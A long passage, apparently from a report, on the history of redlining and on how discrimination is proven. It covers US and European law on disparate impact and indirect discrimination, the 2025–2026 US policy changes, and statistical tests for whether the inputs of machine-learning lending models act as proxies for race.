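Historians still disagree about how far HOLC's influence spread. Brown, in *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story*, puts much of the blame on HOLC's parent, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. In August 1936 the board's journal reported that several hundred lending institutions had begun making their own security maps after demonstrations by the board's staff. Fishback and colleagues reply that spreading a technique is different from sharing the maps, which HOLC tried to keep confidential. Brown also found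 FHA maps of two Wisconsin cities, dated 1934, that already used the four colours, which supports the view that the FHA came first.

The lasting effects are harder to establish. Daniel Aaronson and colleagues compared HOLC's borders with similar lines that could have become borders but did not, and concluded that the maps themselves did long-term damage. Fishback and colleagues doubt this comparison because the mapmakers may have drawn borders where neighbourhoods were already diverging. *On the Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality* (Ali, 2022) compared counties with more and less FHA insurance and found no clear effect on the racial gap in home ownership. It did find that moving from a county at the 25th percentile of FHA activity to one at the 75th widened the racial gap in home values by about 10% to 12% in 1940.

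### From an open rule to a hidden one

In the 1930s the FHA graded places and stated that race was one of its reasons, so place was not yet a disguise for race. Some of its language was euphemistic, and it seldom specified in its manual which groups were "inharmonious". Its maps were more explicit. Brown quotes the legend of one for Athens, Georgia, which gives the percentage of households "Occupied by Negroes".

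The FHA stopped using race in its risk ratings in 1947, and a year later the Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing racial deed restrictions. But private lenders had little legal reason to hide a racial policy until Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968. After that, a lender that wanted to avoid Black borrowers had good reason to cite neighbourhoods, property ages or minimum loan sizes instead of race. A lender with no such aim could use the same criteria, so it was no longer possible to tell from the wording of a policy whether it was meant to exclude Black borrowers.

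### Written rules

A written rule is the most direct proof of purpose, if someone can obtain it. *Black Quotidian*, a digital history based on African-American newspapers, describes how the civil rights organisation NAACP investigated the FHA's rejections of Black applicants for months before obtaining the manual. The FHA had distributed it widely among real estate professionals, but apparently not to the people it turned away. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a landmark study of race in the United States, could then quote the passage on "inharmonious racial groups" and conclude that a federal agency had adopted the segregation practised by private lenders.

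Researchers needed loan records to tell how strictly valuators followed the manual, but the FHA never published them by race or neighbourhood. Several historians report that the agency destroyed its neighbourhood rating maps after a lawsuit in 1969.

### Outcome records

Community groups in Chicago and elsewhere wanted lending figures without having to rely on lenders to volunteer them. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required most banks and savings institutions to publish how much they lent in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used these reports for a series called "The Color of Money". The newspaper found that Atlanta's lenders had made about five times as many loans per thousand houses in white middle-income neighbourhoods as in Black middle-income neighbourhoods.

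The reports did not yet include applications, so lenders could answer that few people in Black neighbourhoods had asked for loans. In 1989 Congress required lenders to report each application, with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. The new data soon showed large gaps in rejection rates, and lenders replied that the data left out credit histories and debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected 38 more facts about each of about 3,000 applications in its area. Lenders had rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Accounting for the extra facts reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. Although critics disputed the quality of the data and the choice of controls, the factors lenders cited clearly explained much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

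Disclosure also depends on honest reporting. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Bank of America $12 million because hundreds of its loan officers had failed to ask applicants about race and sex, then recorded that the applicants had declined to answer.

### Comparison with other lenders

A bank that never advertises in Black neighbourhoods may receive few applications from them, and so have few rejections for investigators to examine. Investigators can detect this by comparing where the bank's applications come from with where those of similar-sized lenders in the same market come from. If those lenders get many applications from a neighbourhood, a lack of demand cannot explain why the bank gets so few.

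The US Department of Justice used this comparison against City National Bank in Los Angeles in 2023, alleging that other lenders received more than six times as many applications each year from mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods as City National did. The bank had opened or acquired 11 branches in twenty years, only one in such a neighbourhood. It disputed the allegations but settled for $31 million.

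The method requires competitors who behave better and do much the same business. If every lender in a city avoids the same streets, none of them stands out. The three-city study of the 1930s makes a rough comparison of this kind, using HOLC as the competitor, but HOLC had a different job. Savings and loan associations may be a better match. They kept lending in areas the FHA refused to insure and adjusted down payments and loan lengths to the risk, so refusal was not the only prudent option.

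### Paired testers

Records show what happened to applicants, but applicants may differ in ways no one wrote down. Paired testing removes many of those differences in advance. An organisation sends two people, one Black and one white, to the same office with matching stories about their income, debts and needs. Each separately writes down what the staff said and offered. A difference in one test may be due to chance, since the two may have met different employees or one may have come on a busy day, so researchers repeat the test many times. Black-box audits of learned systems can use the same idea.

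In a national study published in 2013, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran over 8,000 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents told Black homebuyers about 17% fewer homes than equally qualified white buyers. Few of the Black testers could have detected this from their own visits, because agents usually met them and showed them at least one home.

Testers can also prove individual cases. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, alleged that a Virginia company had repeatedly told her it had no vacant apartments while telling white testers that it did. The Supreme Court held that she could sue even though she had never wanted an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act entitled her to truthful information.

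In lending, testers usually stop before making a formal application, since lying on one can be a crime. Their tests can therefore reveal discouragement at the first meeting but not bias in the final decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent testers to BancorpSouth in Memphis and reported that a loan officer had treated some Black testers worse than their white counterparts. The case, which the bank settled in 2016, also drew on lending records and comparisons with other lenders. The most striking evidence was a recording of an internal meeting about a policy of rejecting minority applicants faster than others.

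### When results alone proved a purpose

Courts have occasionally inferred a racial purpose without a document or a tester. A San Francisco ordinance that did not mention race required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's board of supervisors. Of the city's 320 laundries, about 310 were wooden, and Chinese immigrants owned about 240. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants, while it approved about 80 applicants who were not Chinese and refused only one. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled that officials had applied the ordinance "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

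If the board had refused the same number of applicants at random, the chance of such a complete split would have been less than one in 10^60. That rules out luck, but a difference in fire safety could still have explained the split. The Court could dismiss that explanation because Yick Wo had passed the city's fire and health inspections, and the city offered no other reason for the refusals.

*Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960) concerned a 1957 Alabama law that changed the boundary of the city of Tuskegee from a square to what the Court called an "uncouth twenty-eight-sided figure". The Black residents who sued said the change removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and no white voters. Lower courts dismissed the case before trial, but the Supreme Court sent it back, reasoning that these facts, if proved, would come close to a mathematical demonstration of racial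 purpose. The defendants had suggested no ordinary municipal aim for the new boundary.

In both cases, the split was almost perfect and there was no credible innocent explanation. The Boston figures are much less clear-cut, and courts usually face evidence more like them. The law of disparate impact addresses the separate question of whether a gap in results can be unlawful without proof of purpose.

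### What a forewarned lender could defeat

Written rules were the easiest evidence to eliminate, since a lender could destroy a document or never write it. Paired testing depended on surprise, because staff who recognised a tester, or knew which week the testers were coming, could treat everyone well until the testers left.

Investigators could use lending records and comparisons with competitors without hiding these methods from banks. Every bank covered by the disclosure act knew that regulators and journalists would read its figures. It could improve them honestly by lending more in the neighbourhoods it had avoided, or falsify them and risk a penalty. If investigators counted only applications from mostly Black census tracts, a bank could also raise its total by seeking more applications from white residents of those tracts, without receiving any more from Black borrowers. Investigators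 would need data on the applicants' own race to detect this.

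## Legal tests of effect and of intent

People who investigated redlining mostly looked for proof that a lender meant to keep Black borrowers out. Since 1971, Americans have also been able to challenge some neutral rules because of their effects, whatever the intent behind them. Lawyers call this theory disparate impact. The older theory, disparate treatment, concerns deliberate differences in treatment. A test of effect compares how groups fared and doesn't require an account of how the decision-maker told them apart, while a test of intent requires evidence of a purpose. A machine-learning system that has learned to infer race from hundreds of shopping habits can therefore fail a test of effect even if nobody involved intended to discriminate.

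### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Duke Power company had confined Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments that employed only white people. It ended that policy when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect in July 1965. On the same day, it began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two general aptitude tests, as well as have the high school diploma it already required. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two.

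The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that finding but ruled against the company anyway, because it had not shown that either requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well. White employees without diplomas had been doing them satisfactorily for years. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, nevertheless reads *Griggs* as a case about likely intent, partly because of the suspicious timing of the tests' introduction.

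The same reasoning applies to a computer model. Suppose the lender in the invented town refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%. It will approve everyone in postcode B and nobody in postcode A, so it will approve 10% of the riskier group and 90% of everyone else. An investigator can find this gap from a list of decisions and each applicant's group. The figures would be the same if the model had sorted people the same way by surname, or by a combination of features that nobody could describe.

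### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their rule of thumb is to divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally to treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold.

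The ratio does not account for how many people applied. The last column of this table gives the gap between the two groups' rates in standard errors. A standard error measures how far apart chance alone tends to push the rates. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
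|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | Fail | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | Pass | 0.4 |
| 50 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | Fail | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | Fail | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,900 | 0.82 | Pass | 15.6 |

With ten applicants in each group, a single decision can change whether an employer passes the rule. Even if every applicant in both groups has a 60% chance of being selected, the employer will fail the rule to group 2's disadvantage about a quarter of the time. The employer in the last row passes, though chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 11 percentage points among 20,000 people. The rule is also lenient when most people succeed. A bank that approves 99% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it refuses the second group twenty times as often. Under the Guidelines, investigators should also consider statistical significance, which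 addresses some of these problems.

An employer might try to offset a disparity at one stage of selection by compensating at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency's written test for promotion passed 54% of Black candidates and nearly 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that Black candidates had a higher overall promotion rate than white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence for the test. A plaintiff can therefore challenge one step in a process if there are records of that step.

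### Justification and alternatives

A disparity alone does not make a practice illegal. Under Title VII, a worker must first prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce evidence of a justification, leaving the worker to disprove it. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the statute.

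The employer's defence does little to screen out proxies. Under the Guidelines, an employer can establish it by showing that scores correlate with performance at work. A similar check on the lender in the invented town would show that postcode predicts default very well, but not that it does so only by indicating the borrower's group. Training selects features because they predict the target, so an employer using a learned system tends to have much of the evidence for the defence already. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the defence easier still. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related.

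The search for a less discriminatory alternative therefore matters a great deal. Models trained on the same data with different features or settings can be almost equally accurate but produce different gaps between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, and an alternative approves 58% and 48%, with the same total number of loans and the same losses. The alternative raises the ratio of the two approval rates from 0.70 to 0.83 at no cost to the lender. A plaintiff could find it without learning how the first model encoded race.

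Alternative models seldom perform exactly as well as the ones they would replace. An independent monitor of Upstart's lending model found a version with smaller racial disparities, but by the monitor's final report in 2024, the monitor and Upstart still disagreed about whether it was accurate enough to count as a viable alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve such disputes in the firm's favour. It argues that rejecting an alternative suggests bad intent only if the alternative has no drawback, and that a "reasonably debatable" cost or loss of effectiveness is enough to justify rejecting it. Plaintiffs would also need the training data, or a good substitute, to build an alternative.

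### What a plaintiff must show about causes

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act permits claims based on disparate impact. But it also set a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they had not created. A Dallas non-profit had complained that Texas officials awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The non-profit eventually lost in the trial court, which found that it had not shown that a particular policy caused the pattern.

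For a learned system, this means separating the system's effect from that of the other steps in the process. If an employer advertises mainly to men and then scores the applicants by computer, the small number of women hired doesn't show that the scoring caused the disparity. Comparing the people who entered the scoring stage with those who passed it would isolate the system's effect. Plaintiffs may not have to identify the responsible feature. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed them to treat a decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs seems a good candidate, though an employer could argue that tools for explaining models make separation possible.

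### What counts as evidence of intent

The leading list of evidence for a hidden purpose comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build 190 apartments for a racially mixed group of tenants in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court said that judges could consider the size of a decision's racial effect, its historical background, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedures or criteria, and the minutes and statements of those who made it. The Court held that the developer had not proved a racial purpose, noting that the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure.

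Later that year, an appeals court held that the refusal might still be illegal under the Fair Housing Act because of its effect. The parties settled. An intent test and an effects test could thus lead to different rulings on the same decision.

Statistics can also support an inference of intent, especially when the claim concerns a pattern of decisions. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 individual incidents, and the Court found the combination sufficient to show intent. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to limit disparate impact to practices that suggest likely intent, accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of discrimination.

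Investigators can apply the *Arlington Heights* list to the people who build a learned system. They might find an email proposing a feature because it would exclude a group, or a decision to skip the company's usual review for one model. But if a developer trains a blind system on past outcomes, the records may show only an effort to make it accurate. Under *Feeney*, the developer's knowledge of the racial effect would not be enough to prove intent.

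An intent test can also catch discrimination that a comparison of outcomes misses. If a bank manager uses postcodes to turn away 20 applicants out of 10,000, the approval rates barely change, but a single written instruction could prove intent.

### The case against effects tests

Critics object that disparities have many causes besides discrimination. The Alaskan salmon cannery in *Wards Cove* had mostly nonwhite workers on its canning lines and mostly white workers in other jobs, some of them skilled. The Court refused to infer discrimination from that contrast because the figures did not show who was qualified for the other jobs or had applied for them. The requirement to prove causation answers much of this objection, though a firm may have to pay for a long lawsuit before the requirement helps it. The Office of Legal Counsel also criticises the Guidelines for requiring 34 "essential"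 items of documentation from an employer who wants to prove that its test predicts performance.

A more fundamental objection is that the threat of liability pushes firms to balance their numbers by race. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel, which uses this case as its main example, argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, and that an employer discriminates intentionally when it changes even a neutral practice to alter the racial balance.

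This argument creates a problem for the office's own version of the law. An employer would be liable only if it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial disparity, yet an employer who looked for such an alternative and adopted it to reduce the disparity might be accused of racial balancing. *Ricci* shows that employers do have an incentive to balance numbers. But an employer who can justify its practice has no legal need to change it, and changing the scoring formula for every applicant is different from preferring an individual by race.

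*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends effects tests, arguing that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. It is hard to see why anyone would ask that about an unexplained score unless they had first noticed a racial gap in the results, though a critic could reply that courts can ask it without counting applicants by race.

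There is less evidence about how firms respond to liability. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), a submission opposing the repeal of the effects test in lending, contends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could not give one concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent. It also describes several lenders whose practices became fairer after analysis under the effects test. These examples come from advocates and do not show how often firms quietly adjust their numbers instead.

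### American law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped using effects tests, but Congress has not repealed the statutes behind them and the Supreme Court has not overruled *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*. This change began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted by the housing department (HUD, 2026).

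In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce such regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the department removed a rule that only the government could still enforce.

The change most relevant to credit scoring took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB deleted the effects test from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau reasoned that the Supreme Court had allowed claims based on effects under housing and age discrimination law because those statutes contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics,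 which the bureau reads as referring to a lender's intent. Opponents think this wording also allows claims based on effects. Husch Blackwell says no federal appeals court has settled the matter.

The CFPB's rule still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent. The bureau would have a case against a lender that chose postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but apparently not against one whose system found the same postcodes by itself. Lenders may also continue to test their models for proxies and monitor results by group. Fair housing groups and two firms that analyse lending for discrimination sued over the rule in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

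In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rules and leave the subject to the courts. In August it reopened comments on that proposal and added a second, which would remove disparate impact liability for recipients of its funding (HUD, 2026). Deleting the housing rules would not end disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the statute. Mortgage lenders could still face these claims even if other lenders could not.

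Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions by race. The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact complaints. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, dissented and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases".

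In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office's opinion relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting rights statute to impose liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office applied the same reasoning to employment, which the Court has not done. Its opinion lacks the force of law, and workers can still sue, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

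The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. If the guidelines are withdrawn, courts could still use the four-fifths rule, which has always been only a rule of thumb.

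In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers summarise the race and sex of their workforce. Though less conspicuous, this proposal might do more to weaken detection, because an effects test needs data on S even when it doesn't need the system's inputs. The reports don't show who applied or what a particular tool decided, so they seldom prove a case by themselves, but they can help an investigator decide where to look.

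State officials have kept using effects tests. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting model. The state alleged that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state did not need to allege that anyone at Earnest had chosen the input in order to disadvantage them.

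### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is the most prominent private test of these doctrines on a learned system. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims about effects continue. Mobley had seen only his rejections, some of which arrived almost at once or in the middle of the night. From these he could plausibly allege that an automated system produced unequal results, but not that Workday intended them. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claims. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

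Jill Hughes, who joined the suit later, has asthma and has survived cancer. HR Dive reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim in March 2026 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. The plaintiffs then alleged that hiring algorithms can detect "proxy indicators" of illness, including medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and use them to screen people out.

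On 22 June 2026 Lin let that claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had argued the plaintiffs were not entitled to add a theory of proxy discrimination at this stage, but Lin found that the new allegations fell within the leave to amend. Underwood adds in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that Workday did not challenge whether the allegations were sufficient. Lin therefore did not decide whether relying on such indicators would violate disability law, or whether Workday's software relies on them.

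The same order let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, including for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday as an employer using the tools for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either. Workday calls the allegations false and told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if the technology does not look at protected traits, that does not answer Hughes's allegation. Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and evidence from those tests would be more relevant.

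### Direct discrimination by proxy in Europe

European and British law also have a test of effect, called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic candidates had passed a civil service promotion exam at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but did not have to explain it. Someone rejected by an opaque model is in a very similar position, because they cannot see the reason for the result either.

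In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered a system of pay supplements whose criteria workers could not understand. A Danish union had shown that women at the company earned on average 6.85% less than men. The Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate, so the system's opacity counted against the employer.

The larger difference from American law concerns direct discrimination, the nearest equivalent of disparate treatment. A criterion that corresponds closely enough to a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination even if nobody meant harm. The English town of Eastleigh gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that this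 was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Hay* (2013), where a French bank had given benefits to employees who married, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry.

Such cases depend on a legal rule that ties the criterion to the characteristic. In *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found no such tie between supporting gay marriage and being gay, because people of every sexual orientation support it. Statistical proxies such as the invented town's postcodes, which identify a person's group correctly nine times in ten, would probably not be exact enough for this kind of claim.

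*CHEZ* (2015) suggests another way to establish direct discrimination when a proxy matches a protected group only loosely. An electricity company in Bulgaria placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them, and no higher than 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The complainant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma. Under this test, as in an American court, the reason for the practice matters, but hostility is not required. Applying the test to a trained model again raises the question of whether the model has reasons.

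### Rules about the variable itself

A law can also regulate the proxy itself instead of its effect or purpose. An Illinois statute that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California's 2025 regulations on automated hiring define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis. This definition follows the simplest statistical account of proxies, and it leaves open how close the correlation must be and in which population it should be measured.

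The legal scholar Frank Fagan has proposed a cap on a variable's proxy power. A numerical cap would let a regulator act before any gap in outcomes appeared, and without proof of anyone's purpose. However, the cap would have to cover combinations of variables. Suppose a lender has ten yes-or-no features, unrelated to one another within each group, and each predicts S with an AUC of 0.65. A regulator who checked them one by one against a cap of 0.70 would pass them all. Together, though, they predict S with an AUC of 0.91, slightly better than postcode does in the invented town.

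## Testing whether the inputs reveal the attribute

Lenders already screen their variables, with or without a legal cap. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how firms comply with fair lending law, describes the usual routine. Staff read through a model's inputs for forbidden attributes and anything with no intuitive link to creditworthiness, then look for inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many firms keep red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. Regulators have never said how high a correlation is too high, so practice varies by firm.

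### What an average misses

Correlation measures how closely two variables rise and fall together. Its absolute value ranges from 0 to 1. Like mutual information, it averages over everyone in the data, so it can be low for a feature that reveals a lot about a few people.

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and 1% of its people belong to a certain club, all of them from the group S = 1. Knowing that someone is a member therefore reveals their group with certainty. But membership has a correlation of only 0.10 with S and mutual information of only 0.01 bits, because 99% of people don't belong, and not belonging reveals almost nothing about a person's group. A yes-or-no fact that matches the group for 60% of people scores higher on both measures (0.20 and 0.03 bits), although it leaves everyone's group uncertain. Despite the club's low scores, a learned system with enough examples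 could treat its members differently from everyone else.

Weerts and colleagues found this problem in Adult, a research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They scored each categorical feature's mutual information with sex on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored highest, at only 0.271. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The score was low because the other categories, such as "own child", included many people of both sexes. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the counts behind each score. Everyone born in Laos was in the same racial category, but they were more cautious about this pattern because the data contained only 23 such people.

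### The most revealing part of a feature

Sharma proposes to measure a feature by its most revealing values instead of its average. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a group and calculate π, its share of all the records.
2. Divide the feature's values into regions. Each category can be its own region, and a numerical feature such as income can be split into, say, ten bands with equal numbers of people.
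3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and take the highest.
4. Flag the feature if that share is at least T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B is the Bayes factor the tester requires, which means a group member must be B times as likely as a non-member to fall in the region. The formula for T comes from Bayes' rule. Before the tester looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π / (1 − π). A Bayes factor of B multiplies those odds by B, and converting the new odds to a probability gives T.

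A simpler rule would flag any feature with a region where at least 95% of people belong to the group, but it would require much stronger evidence for a small group than for a large one. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1. If the group makes up half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the evidence must multiply them by 19. If the group makes up 3%, the odds start at 3 to 97 and the evidence must multiply them by about 614.

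| Group's share of the population (π) | Bayes factor that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Cut-off T if B is always 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 synthetic records in which the group made up 20%, which gave a threshold T of 0.826 with B = 19. The three strongly revealing features in the table all exceeded this threshold.

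| Synthetic feature | Highest share of members in any region | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises smoothly with the value | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Members concentrated in one band near the middle | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| A rare value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

On the Adult data, with B again at 19, the test flagged "husband" for men, "wife" for women and several countries of birth for racial groups. Being born in the United States had more mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in the Philippines did, but of the two, the test flagged only the Philippines. Of the people born there, 95% belonged to that group, compared with 1% of those born in the United States.

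These comparisons somewhat favour the new test, because Sharma designed two of the three synthetic features to be revealing in just one place. Sharma's employer, the lender Upstart, also funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Still, anyone can check the arithmetic, and it shows a weakness in the averages.

The choice of B is harder to defend. In the invented town from earlier sections, the group's 90% share of postcode A amounts to a Bayes factor of 9, so postcode passes with B = 19 and fails with B = 3. Sharma uses both values and leaves the choice to each organisation. One suggestion is to use features that everyone already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. This would make the screen consistent with past practice, but it would also build in any past mistakes.

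A low threshold for small groups also gives odd results. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other race", which made up 0.8% of the data, although four fifths of the people born there did not belong to that category. If a tester checks hundreds of small regions for several groups, some regions will look revealing by chance, and taking the highest share selects those. Sharma therefore used a cautious lower estimate of each share and ignored values with fewer than 30 people.

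### Twenty-five weak clues

Features that each pass the test alone can still reveal S together, like the ten in the previous section. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, since many later graduates are women. But anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man.

A careful reviewer might spot the one telling combination in that example, but many weak clues are harder to notice. Suppose we have two equal groups and 25 yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they own a pet or shop at a certain chain. Each fact matches the person's group 60% of the time, and within each group the facts are unrelated to one another. A single fact then carries about 0.03 bits of information about S. Its Bayes factor is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so among people with the same answer, at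 most 60% belong to one group. Sharma's test flags a fact only if that share is at least 95% with B = 19, or 75% with B = 3, so all 25 facts pass either way.

If we guess whether someone belongs to the group by going with the majority of the 25 facts, we are right about 85% of the time. The guess is much more reliable for some people. At least 17 of the facts point to the group for 27% of its members but only 0.4% of non-members, so more than 98% of the people with such a count belong to the group.

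Dropping one fact hardly helps, because the guess is still right almost 84% of the time with the remaining 24 facts and a coin toss to settle ties. Yet most of the people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said their firms reduced disparities mainly by removing one feature at a time and retraining. Sharma would leave joint proxies to disparate impact tests, which US federal agencies have largely stopped using.

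### Predicting S from everything at once

Testers can remedy this by training a second model to predict S from all the permitted inputs together. Ceccon and colleagues used such models to get the AUC figures in the first section. Testers should check the model's predictions on people who were not in its training data. In the 25-fact example, each fact alone predicts S with an AUC of 0.60, while a count of all 25 predicts it with an AUC of 0.92.

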